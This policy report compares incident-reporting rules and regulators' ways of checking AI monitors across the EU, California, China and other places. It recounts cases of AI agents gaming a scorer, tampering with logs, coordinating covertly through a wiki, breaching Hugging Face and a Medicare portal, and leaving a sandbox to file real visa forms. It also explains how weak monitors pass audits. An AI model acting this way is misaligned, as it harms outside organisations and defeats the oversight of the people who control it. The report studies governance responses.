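| Possible start | What people at OpenAI knew or could have known | Five days later |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet | 31 May |
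| 5 July | Agents had crashed an internal tool | 10 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an unknown AI agent | 21 July |
| 19 July | An alert had exposed suspicious activity by OpenAI's own agents | 24 July |
| 20 July | Investigators had linked those agents to Hugging Face | 25 July |

The first two dates can't apply to the breach of Hugging Face, which began on 11 July, so they could matter only if the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own tool was itself a serious breach. The strongest candidate is 20 July. There is also a case for 16 July, because a company that was running hacking tests and had just had a security incident might have wondered whether the unknown agent was its own.

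If the Commission official's account is right, OpenAI met even the deadline that runs from 16 July, although some of its staff had seen the warning signs seven weeks earlier. The rule depends on what "the provider" knows, and in a large company the relevant facts can be split between two teams that don't talk to each other. A stricter rule would start the period when any responsible employee has facts that, taken together with the company's other records, point to an incident. This would encourage companies to pass warnings on quickly, but it could also punish them for honestly missing a connection that is obvious only in hindsight.

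### California's threshold

Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This is clearly right for the categories that require death, injury or a catastrophe.

It is less clear whether the incident fits the category for models that deceive their developer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored their answers and also tried to tamper with logs. The test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke this kind of deception. OpenAI itself described the incident as a "warning shot" about loss of control, which makes it hard for an official to argue that cheating on a test is too minor to show a materially increased risk of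 catastrophe.

Fischer and Presta find that no agent breakout so far has clearly met California's definition of a reportable incident. The New York and Illinois laws that take effect in 2027 use essentially the same definition, so their shorter reporting deadline makes no difference to such incidents.

### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had filled DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, with roughly 17,000 posts. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). For about two months in the spring, the agents had used it to pass messages to one another.

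OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day and admitted that it had not disclosed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports, citing Reuters, that the company's leadership had known for weeks. OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour and published one on 16 September, along with further cases.

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI formally reported the wiki incident to the EU. The Next Web reports that the Commission confirmed a filing about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published later in September, says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki incident. Euractiv's account is more persuasive because it distinguishes between the two incidents, while the Commission's remarks about an incident report could easily have referred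 to the earlier Hugging Face breach.

The Act probably didn't require a report on the wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it hard to fit the wiki into any of the Act's four harms, since a dormant site filling up with agents' messages falls far short of serious damage to property. Yet the wiki resembled the message board behind the Hugging Face breach, because in both cases agents that should have worked separately found a place to exchange information. A regulator that learned of the wiki in the spring would have had an early example of the behaviour that caused much greater harm in July.

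The wiki case also shows a problem with relying on companies to notice incidents. Hennis points out that a search of public forums, one of the Code's suggested monitoring methods, could have found thousands of posts on an almost abandoned site.

A week after the wiki report, independent researchers described another case from May, in which OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The researchers said the agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could confirm only that the agents had performed harmless tasks and retrieved public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on RubyGems. Euractiv presented this as a breach of the rules in its headline, but acknowledged in the article that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

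### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare statistics. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. According to Fischer and Presta, the company waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. That means OpenAI discovered the breach in about August, roughly two months after it happened.

OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

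If the breach had only minor effects, it would fall below California's threshold and probably outside the four harms in the EU's Act. The Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches might cover it, depending on how strictly "serious" is interpreted. But even a prompt report to the AI Office in Brussels would not have informed the Australian government that an agent had been in its portal. The incident rules for frontier models in the EU, California and New York require developers to report to regulators, but not to warn the organisation that their agent broke into.

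This is a serious omission, because the affected organisation can often do the most with an early warning. It can close the route, check what the agent copied, and save logs that it would otherwise delete. A two-sentence message in August would have been enough for the Australian agency to start this work.

### The visa applications

Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, without breaking into any system. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

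Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government and disclosed them publicly in October. No EU or state rule seems to have required this, since the applications caused no serious harm. Under the voluntary federal guidance published later that month, the event looks much like a "control incident", because the model left the practice environment without being told to. The White House's demand for immediate disclosure would also cover the event, but it came afterwards.

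Anthropic disclosed another case at the same time, in which a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The model sent it in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police criticised the delay, which they put at roughly two months. Almost all of that time passed before Anthropic detected the tip, so even with a 24-hour reporting deadline that ran from detection, the police would have heard only a few days sooner.

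| Incident | When the agents acted | Who noticed | When outsiders learned the cause | EU report required? | Covered by California's law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Breach from 11 July, after signs in May | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19 July | 21 July | Probably, because a released model took part | No, according to officials |
| German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers; OpenAI's leadership also knew for weeks | September | Probably not | No |
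| Medicare portal | June | OpenAI, in about August | September | Only if it was a serious cybersecurity breach | No |
| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | October | Probably not | No |

### Covering tests and near misses

GovAI's policy brief, published on 18 September 2026, makes seven recommendations. It proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations, better ways to trace an agent to its developer, rules on which data companies must keep, legal protection for early reports, and checks that companies fix what failed.

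Including training and testing is the easiest of these to defend, because the Hugging Face breach began there. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents before release, through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. This might work for companies that sign the Code. But if Küsters is right that Article 2(8) exempts pre-release tests, guidance can't make reporting binding, and the EU would have to amend the Act.

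American states have begun to cover development. Zhang notes that Illinois expressly includes development among the activities that bring a company under its law, and that California counts computing used for retraining. But the main disclosure duties in these laws still depend on deployment.

A duty to report near misses would have applied to OpenAI's security incident of 5 July. With a five-day limit, the report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face. No regulator could have prevented the breach in a day. Writing the report would have helped more, because someone would have had to ask what the agents had been doing with the tool and might have found the team that had known since May.

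The main objection is that officials would be overloaded with reports. If developers sent in 20,000 reports a year and an official spent one hour on each, the work would take about 12 people working full time before any investigation began. A low threshold could also make a case like Hugging Face hard to find among thousands of failed attempts to open a forbidden file. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that existing proposals for reporting systems differ and sometimes conflict in their design choices and policy goals. If the goal is to stop an attack, reaching an outside system without permission would be a workable trigger for reporting. It would cover all four cases described here and leave out most of the failed attempts.

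### Independent investigations

OpenAI allowed outside researchers to examine the Hugging Face breach, although no law required it. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, beyond the removals it notes, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

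OpenAI also set the period the investigation would cover, defining the scope of the incident as 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt. That leaves out the behaviour staff had noticed in May, the response to the outage on 5 July, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. The investigation could therefore explain what the agents did to Hugging Face much better than why OpenAI failed to stop them earlier. In late September, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, another group of researchers published a technical reconstruction of the attack, and OpenAI said the reconstruction was consistent with activity it was already investigating.

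METR wants independent investigators to look for the incidents' root causes. According to The Decoder, this would include searching training data for similar incidents and ideally removing parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Such experiments could show whether training had rewarded the agents for communicating in secret, but they are expensive and need deep access to a company's most valuable secrets. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

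Early findings risk becoming the accepted explanation. Küsters at first read the Hugging Face case as a textbook example of reward hacking, in which a model seeks a high score by unintended means. Further details showed that this explained the agents' motive but not how they had organised themselves. Early accounts also described one or two agents, whereas METR later found about 700. But the Medicare case shows the downside of waiting for certainty before sending even a brief first notice.

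### Tracing agents and keeping evidence

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but for five days it did not know whom to contact. More reliable attribution would help, though it is difficult. An agent that has escaped its sandbox can't be trusted to identify itself. The developer could mark all traffic that leaves its network, but OpenAI's agents also launched attacks from an application they had taken over on another company's cloud service, and those attacks would not have carried OpenAI's marks.

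Attribution depends partly on records that the developer keeps, so GovAI wants the law to specify those records. The wiki researchers had to rebuild deleted pages from the site's edit history. If the site's owner had erased that history too, only OpenAI could have reconstructed what its agents had written.

Some of this evidence is dangerous to publish because the agents in the Hugging Face case found previously unknown security flaws in software that other companies also use. The makers of that software need the technical details immediately, while other developers mainly need to know that agents with separate tasks had begun to work together. OpenAI could have shared that fact in May without revealing the flaws.

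### Legal protection for candid companies

Hoefer observes that a frank report can be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. For example, on 3 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records because it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. This may make other companies' lawyers more cautious about disclosure.

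GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* made a similar proposal for companies that take part in a reporting scheme. The paper also suggested that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as long as they report in good faith.

A broad safe harbour that protected companies from all liability for incidents they report would be a mistake. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have broken into Hugging Face through carelessness and avoided any claim for the damage by promptly emailing a report. A narrower rule could stop courts from using the report as evidence while leaving the logs, the witnesses and the damage open to investigation. It could also apply only to companies that report within a few days and warn the affected organisation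 at the same time. OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face would probably have qualified under that rule, but its email to Australia, sent a month after the discovery, would not.

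## How authorities check that providers comply

An authority can't watch every AI service itself, so it has to check whether providers monitor their own services properly. It can read a provider's documents, test the service, inspect the company on site or rely on outside assessors. All four methods can show that a monitoring system exists, but it is much harder to find out whether the system catches most deviations.

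In the earlier example, with 1,000,000 conversations and 1,000 real problems a day, a detector with 95% recall and 1% false alarms raises 10,940 flags. A detector with the same false-alarm rate but only 20% recall raises 10,190. It misses 800 real problems a day instead of 50, yet its logs are almost as full and its reviewers almost as busy. The provider can also show an official the 200 problems it found that day, which may well impress an official who doesn't know there were 1,000.

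### The Chinese checklist

Appendix B of the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 describes how to assess a service. Providers use it for in-house assessments, and regulators and third-party evaluators can use it as a reference. Section B.2.2.3 covers monitoring. In CSET's translation, an assessor checks the provider's documents for six items, all of which a provider with a bad detector could supply.

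| What the assessor looks for | What the provider of the bad detector could show |
|---|---|
| A system for monitoring the safety of inputs | The detector's design and the rules for using it |
| A plan for detecting malicious input attacks | A description of the keyword list and the classifier |
| Monitoring logs or records | 10,190 flags a day |
| Methods for regular monitoring and evaluation | A schedule and a written procedure |
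| Emergency management measures for the model | A list of who may switch off which feature |
| Records of monitoring and of how the provider handled security issues | 200 cases a day, each with a note of the response |

If any of the six is missing, the result is "non-compliant". If all are present, the provider passes, because the section sets no minimum recall or maximum false-alarm rate. It also doesn't specify how many log entries to read, though the same appendix calls for a random sample of at least 10% of records on the sources of training data.

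Under Section B.2.3.5, the assessor also checks the people who do the monitoring. The assessor reviews how many there are and the records of improvements, and interviews them to see whether they understand their duties and can perform them. The interviews could reveal that the listed staff don't actually do the monitoring. But a reviewer who sees only flagged conversations could answer every question well without knowing that the detector misses four out of five problems.

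Other checks in the appendix are more practical. The assessor tests the protection of intellectual property by entering test questions and observing the service's responses. For the setting that keeps users' messages out of training, the assessor uses it and checks that collection stops. The standard does not include a similar test for monitoring, although an assessor could enter known attacks and count how many the detector flags. The standard's numerical pass marks apply to the model's answers, not to the monitor.

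Checking documents takes little technical knowledge, and different assessors should reach much the same result. The checklist also catches providers that have no monitor or never act on its flags, which may be the more common failing among small companies. But a pass is evidence only that the provider has set up a monitoring process.

### Filing, annual reviews and inspections in China

Filing brings many services to the regulator's attention. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that the CAC listed 72 newly filed generative AI services and 49 newly registered applications for March and April 2026. That is about 60 a month, on top of those already on the register. The regulator would probably need a large technical staff to test each of them thoroughly every year.

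Article 26 of the measures on human-like services requires providers to file their algorithms, report changes and cancel the filing when they stop providing the service. The cyberspace authorities check the filed materials every year. Under Article 27, the provincial branches of the CAC must also review providers' safety assessment reports in writing each year. According to City-Yuwa Partners' translation, they must verify the situation as well, but the article doesn't specify how. A provincial office could meet this requirement by phoning the provider or by asking for a demonstration of the detector.

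If a provider hasn't carried out its assessment as the measures require, the provincial office must order it to do a new one by a set date. The office may also inspect the company on site if it considers this necessary. Latham & Watkins describe the order as optional too, but the translation makes only the inspection optional. Under either reading, Article 27 inspections are most likely for providers whose assessments are missing or defective, so they may miss the provider of the bad detector if its report is complete and well written.

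Article 19 of the 2023 Interim Measures gives the authorities a general power to inspect generative AI services and obliges providers to explain how their algorithms work and to supply technical and data support. Article 29 of the newer measures also requires cooperation with inspections.

An inspection could reveal the bad detector if the inspectors compared its records with users' complaints. Article 21 requires providers to accept and answer complaints, so both sets of records should be available. Suppose that in one month the detector found 6,000 real problems, and users separately made 60 justified complaints about individual conversations. The inspectors find that the detector had flagged only 12 of those 60. Its recall is therefore about 12/60, or 20%, and the total number of problems is roughly

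6,000 × 60 / 12 = 30,000.

With only 60 complaints, the true recall could be from about 12% to 32%, but even 32% is bad. The method assumes that users are as likely to complain about a problem the detector flagged as about one it missed. It works poorly for flattery, because people rarely complain about a companion that agrees with them.

Three other articles give the authorities further ways to supervise providers:

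- **App stores (Article 25).** They must check whether a human-like service has completed its safety assessment and filing. They can refuse an app that breaks the rules, add a warning, suspend it or remove it. This puts strong pressure on companies that skip the paperwork, but a store has no duty to test the monitor.
- **Summons (Article 29).** If authorities find a fairly serious safety risk or an incident, they can summon the company's legal representative or main responsible person. The provider must then fix the problem. A summons may get the attention of a chief executive who has ignored the safety team, but only after someone has noticed the problem.
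- **Sandbox (Article 28).** The CAC is to promote a shared testing platform, and providers are encouraged to connect to it for technical innovation and safety tests. A provider that doubts its own detector could learn a lot there. One that doesn't want to know can stay away.

Dong and Wang want Chinese supervision to move from checking formal compliance towards checking whether the measures fit the actual risks. Their proposals include a risk test before launch. The test would be most useful if it covered both the model and the detector, and if the regulator repeated it while the service was running.

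### Reports and requests in the European Union

Checks under the European Code of Practice also start with documents, but these are much more revealing than the Chinese checklist. A signatory must give the AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of approving it internally. By the time it puts a model on the market, it must also provide a model report, with redactions only where national security laws require them. The full report may be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and receives an interim version first.

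According to the European Commission's text of the Code, the report must describe every safety measure, its limits and why it is adequate. It must compare the risks the model poses when safeguards are in place with those it poses when testers draw out its full capabilities. It must also include available reports from independent evaluators, or justify why none took part.

A signatory that knew its monitor missed 80% of dangerous requests would have to include this among the monitor's limits. But the Code doesn't expressly require signatories to measure what share of deviations their monitors miss, so a signatory that has never measured this could write an honest report without mentioning the problem.

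At least once a year, signatories must also assess whether they have followed their own frameworks. They record any failures and the reasons for them, and plan remedies if there is a risk of further failures. This self-assessment could be more useful to a regulator than the framework, because it covers what the company did. The Code requires signatories to send the AI Office every update of the framework, but it doesn't expressly require them to send the assessment. The AI Office can ask for it, since signatories must keep records of their processes and main decisions to show that they follow the Code.

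Article 91 of the AI Act empowers the Commission to request documents and information from providers, whether or not they have signed the Code. Signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes demands about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

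In a speech on 14 October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office's requests also covered monitoring of how people use models, along with security and external evaluation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. A formal request lets the AI Office ask a precise question, such as what share of known attacks the monitor caught in the company's last test. The answer would also show if the company has never run such a test.

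### When the Commission tests a model

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to check compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. For ordinary compliance checks, the Commission therefore asks for documents first, and a company with persuasive documents is less likely to have its model evaluated.

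The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the request for access to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. An implementing regulation supplies the practical details. It has been in force since 10 August 2026 and also covers the choice of experts and the provider's right to respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

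Under the regulation, the European Commission's decision to request access must specify the technical means, tools and components that the provider has to make available. It can also set minimum speeds and volumes. These minimums matter because an evaluation may need many thousands of requests, and a provider could make it nearly useless by answering only a few hundred a day. The law firm CMS noted that, under the draft regulation, access could extend to source code, model parameters and the infrastructure that hosts the model.

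The components that experts can access determine whether an evaluation would reveal a bad monitor. If they receive only the bare model, they can assess its behavior but not the monitor. To assess the monitor, they would need access to the service as it runs for customers, with the monitor switched on, and to the monitor's records of their own requests. The regulation seems broad enough to allow such access if it suits the purpose of the evaluation.

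Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the evaluation power covers models before release. The Act's exemption for research and testing makes it doubtful how far the power applies to those models. A monitor for a running public service has a much firmer legal basis.

Under Article 93, the Commission can act on its findings by asking a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that it could use the last three measures "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls a recall the Act's most severe remedy and considers it new for the Commission to raise the possibility in connection with specific incidents. If a provider's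 monitoring were inadequate, the remedy would normally be to improve it, so a recall would make sense only if the model were too dangerous to run in the meantime.

The AI Office may learn about a provider's poor monitoring from people with direct knowledge of it. According to Mätzler, it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. A companion app company that notices the model developer's filter letting obvious self-harm content through, or an engineer who has seen the internal test results, could tell the AI Office where to look.

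### California's public frameworks and whistleblowers

California relies much more on publication. When large frontier developers publish risk summaries alongside their safety frameworks, they must state to what extent outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Where possible, they must describe what they removed and why, and they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

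The AI Office reads nearly complete documents in confidence, while in California anyone can read a partial version. Publication lets researchers, competitors and former employees notice claims that don't match what they know. Senate Bill 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A provider with a poor detector could still pass this check, because "We monitor all traffic with automated classifiers" is true even if the classifiers miss 80% of problems.

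An employee is more likely to know the miss rate. The Californian law bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

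This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law on frontier AI.

Suppose an engineer reports that the company's monitor misses most conversations in which users plan to hurt themselves. This isn't a catastrophic risk as the frontier law defines it, so the report would be protected only if the failure broke that law, for example because the company had promised better monitoring in its framework. The engineer would have a much stronger case if the monitor missed most requests for help with biological weapons. Contract workers who review flagged conversations probably have no protection under these provisions, even though they may be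 among the first to notice a pattern.

### Outside auditors and embedded assessors

On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

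The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the auditors have standards to apply. This may be harmless if the auditors spend January getting to know the companies, but it would be more worrying if the first contracts set a narrow scope that the auditors could not easily change later.

Depending on the standards, an auditor could check whether a control is well designed on paper, whether staff operate it as described, or whether it achieves its purpose. The bad detector would probably pass the first two checks, because it runs all day and reviewers read its flags and record what they do. It would fail the third, so the January standards should require auditors to measure how many known deviations a monitor catches. Otherwise the audits could cost more than the Chinese checklist while checking much the same things.

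Two of these companies have also let outside researchers work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six employees of METR would have access like its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire specialise in tools for understanding what happens inside AI models.

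| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Six METR employees | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| What the company may remove | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information |
| Other influence on publication | It can't veto a report | It can request delays |

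Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Embedded assessors have a better chance of finding a bad monitor than anyone who only reads reports. They can ask engineers which failures worry them, look at conversations that raised no flag, and follow up on an odd result the next day. The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face breach had a combined six days, and OpenAI chose the period of investigation. Assessors who work at the company for months depend much less on what it decides to show them.

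Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can criticise Anthropic but can't order it to repair a monitor. METR also has access because Anthropic agreed to give it. An assessor that wants to keep its access may hesitate to publish a harsh finding, even if the company never threatens to withdraw it.

OpenAI could also use its power to redact confidential information to withhold a monitor's miss rate. A company has a legitimate reason to do this because the figure is useful to attackers, but readers can't judge the monitor without it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a rough range immediately and give a regulator the exact figure and the kinds of attack missed.

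The European Code offers a model for limiting delays in publishing evaluators' findings. When a signatory gives independent evaluators access as part of monitoring after release, it can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. It also can't retaliate against the evaluators for publishing if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing user data. OpenAI has signed the Code, but it isn't clear that its embedded assessors count as such evaluators.

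These arrangements also cover very few companies. A start-up that runs a companion app on someone else's model will probably never have an embedded assessor, and the assessors at the model's developer may concentrate on cyberattacks or loss of control. Even excellent assessors might not check whether the app recognises a user in danger.

### Measuring what a monitor misses

The methods would deal with the bad detector quite differently.

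| Method | Examples | Would it notice a monitor that misses most deviations? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Chinese checklist and annual review; EU model reports; Californian frameworks | Only if the provider has measured the misses and reports them |
| Testing the service | Commission evaluations; voluntary Chinese sandbox | Yes, if the test includes the monitor |
| Inspecting on site | Provincial branches of the CAC | Possibly, if inspectors compare the logs with complaints or other evidence |
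| Relying on outside assessors | Auditors under the White House accord; embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | Probably, if their scope includes the monitor and they test it |

Whistleblowers could reveal the problem under any of these methods, but an authority can't plan its supervision around them.

The simplest direct test is to plant known deviations and count how many the monitor flags. Twenty cases are enough to identify a poor monitor. One that catches 20% of deviations has about a 0.3% chance of flagging ten or more of the 20, while one that catches 95% is almost certain to do so. Distinguishing a monitor that catches 95% from one that catches 85% would take a few hundred cases.

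Reading random conversations that raised no flag is far less efficient. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at two minutes each would spend 333 hours and find about eight problems that the bad detector had missed. However, this method can reveal kinds of deviation that nobody thought to plant.

When an authority plants test cases, the provider shouldn't know which accounts are involved, or it could watch them more closely. Ofcom planned to use its own accounts and devices to examine X and Grok, and other authorities could do the same. To test for flattery or dependence, testers would have to keep conversations going for weeks. In China they would also need to register their own emergency contacts, since a convincing message about suicide should lead to a call to those contacts.

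The testers should also send ordinary messages and count the false alarms. Otherwise, a provider could pass by lowering its threshold during the test until the monitor flagged nearly everything.

An authority can test a provider's monitoring by submitting test cases from outside, but it usually needs the provider's records to find out which ones the monitor caught, because a flag may have no effect visible to users. The European Commission could probably demand those records as part of an evaluation, and Chinese inspectors could ask for them under their general powers. California's frontier law gives the state no comparable power of routine inspection, so the company's own auditors and assessors would have to run the test there.

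## What enforcement has found and punished

The maximum fine for failing to monitor a generative AI service ranges from about $30,000 for a companion app in China to several billion euros for a very large technology company in the EU. So far, though, authorities have mostly acted on problems they can see from outside, such as missing registrations, missing labels and illegal content.

### Fines and other penalties

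Under Article 30 of the Chinese measures on human-like services, as translated by City-Yuwa Partners, the authorities punish a provider under another law or administrative regulation if one covers the violation. If none does, they issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the fault by a set date. They can also make it stop registering new users. If the provider refuses to correct the fault, or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and can add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangered people's lives or health and caused actual harm.

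The reference to other laws matters because those laws have much larger fines. The amended Cybersecurity Law allows up to 10 million yuan for the most serious violations, and the Personal Information Protection Law up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. They cover subjects such as network security, illegal content and personal data. Neither has a rule about an AI companion that has become too flattering, so a provider that failed to correct this would probably face only the small fines, while a leak of the same users' conversations could cost it hundreds of times as much.

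The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI are milder still. PwC China explains that regulators removed the draft's provisions for fining providers and permanently ending a service. Where no other law applies, the authorities first order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious.

In the EU, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the same 3% limit applies to providers that ignore an information request or refuse access to a model, although the Lawfare article gives a lower limit for these cases, 1% of turnover or €7.5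 million.

National authorities can impose the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, for breaches of the bans in Article 5. These bans now cover image generators without reasonable safeguards against sexual deepfakes.

California's frontier law allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Violations include failing to report a critical safety incident and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, though smaller ones also have to report incidents. From January 2027, New York's law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

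| Rules | Largest fine or civil penalty | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| China: human-like interaction measures | 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if life or health suffers | Providers whose violation no other law covers |
| China: amended Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan | Network operators, in the gravest cases |
| EU: general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Model providers |
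| EU: bans in Article 5 | €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher | Companies that break a ban; small companies face the lower figure |
| California: SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers |
| New York: RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million | Large frontier developers |
| New York: companion law | $15,000 a day | Operators of AI companions |
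| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 30 million won, about $20,000 | Operators that ignore a correction order, among others |

California's companion chatbot law instead lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so the cost to a company depends on how many users go to court.

### China's campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC does much of its visible enforcement through "Qinglang" ("clear and bright") campaigns, in which local offices focus on one subject for several months. It began a campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2025. According to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026), the Shanghai office penalised three AI apps that had offered services without completing the required procedure. The Zhejiang office ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that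 had not had a security assessment.

All four cases were about missing paperwork. The Zhejiang app may well have been dangerous too, since criminals use face-swapping for fraud, but the regulator only had to show that no assessment had been done. Unregistered services were also easy to find at the time, because only 346 generative AI services had completed the filing by March 2025.

For the rest of the 2025 campaign, the CAC planned to focus on AI-generated rumours and vulgar content, and to build a technical monitoring system, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).

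The next campaign began on 30 April 2026 and was to last four months. Its first phase dealt more directly with the duty to monitor. According to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026), the targets included "inadequate security review capabilities" as well as missing filings, unsafe training data, data poisoning and weak labelling. *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), by the official news agency Xinhua, also mentions checks on the safety review mechanisms of large models. The second phase targeted harmful content, such as misinformation, violence and impersonation.

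| | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, probably second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products | More than 3,500 | More than 14,000 | 2,400 apps |
| Pieces of content | More than 960,000 | More than 6 million | More than 5.6 million |
| Accounts | More than 3,700 | More than 26,000 | 49,000 |

The figures in the last column come from a machine-written summary, OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), which doesn't name the phase. They can't be totals for the whole campaign, because two are lower than the results the CAC already announced in July.

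It is also unclear whether all 14,000 products were removed. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) says they were. The Chinese summary in *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, uses *chuzhi*, which means "dealt with" and could include an order to fix something. The summary uses the word for removal from sale only for about 1,300 other AI goods and nine open-source datasets.

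The CAC announced these results on 6 July, 67 days after the start. They average about 209 products a day, or roughly seven for each of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions. At that rate, officials can check apps against a register of filings but can't thoroughly test their monitoring systems.

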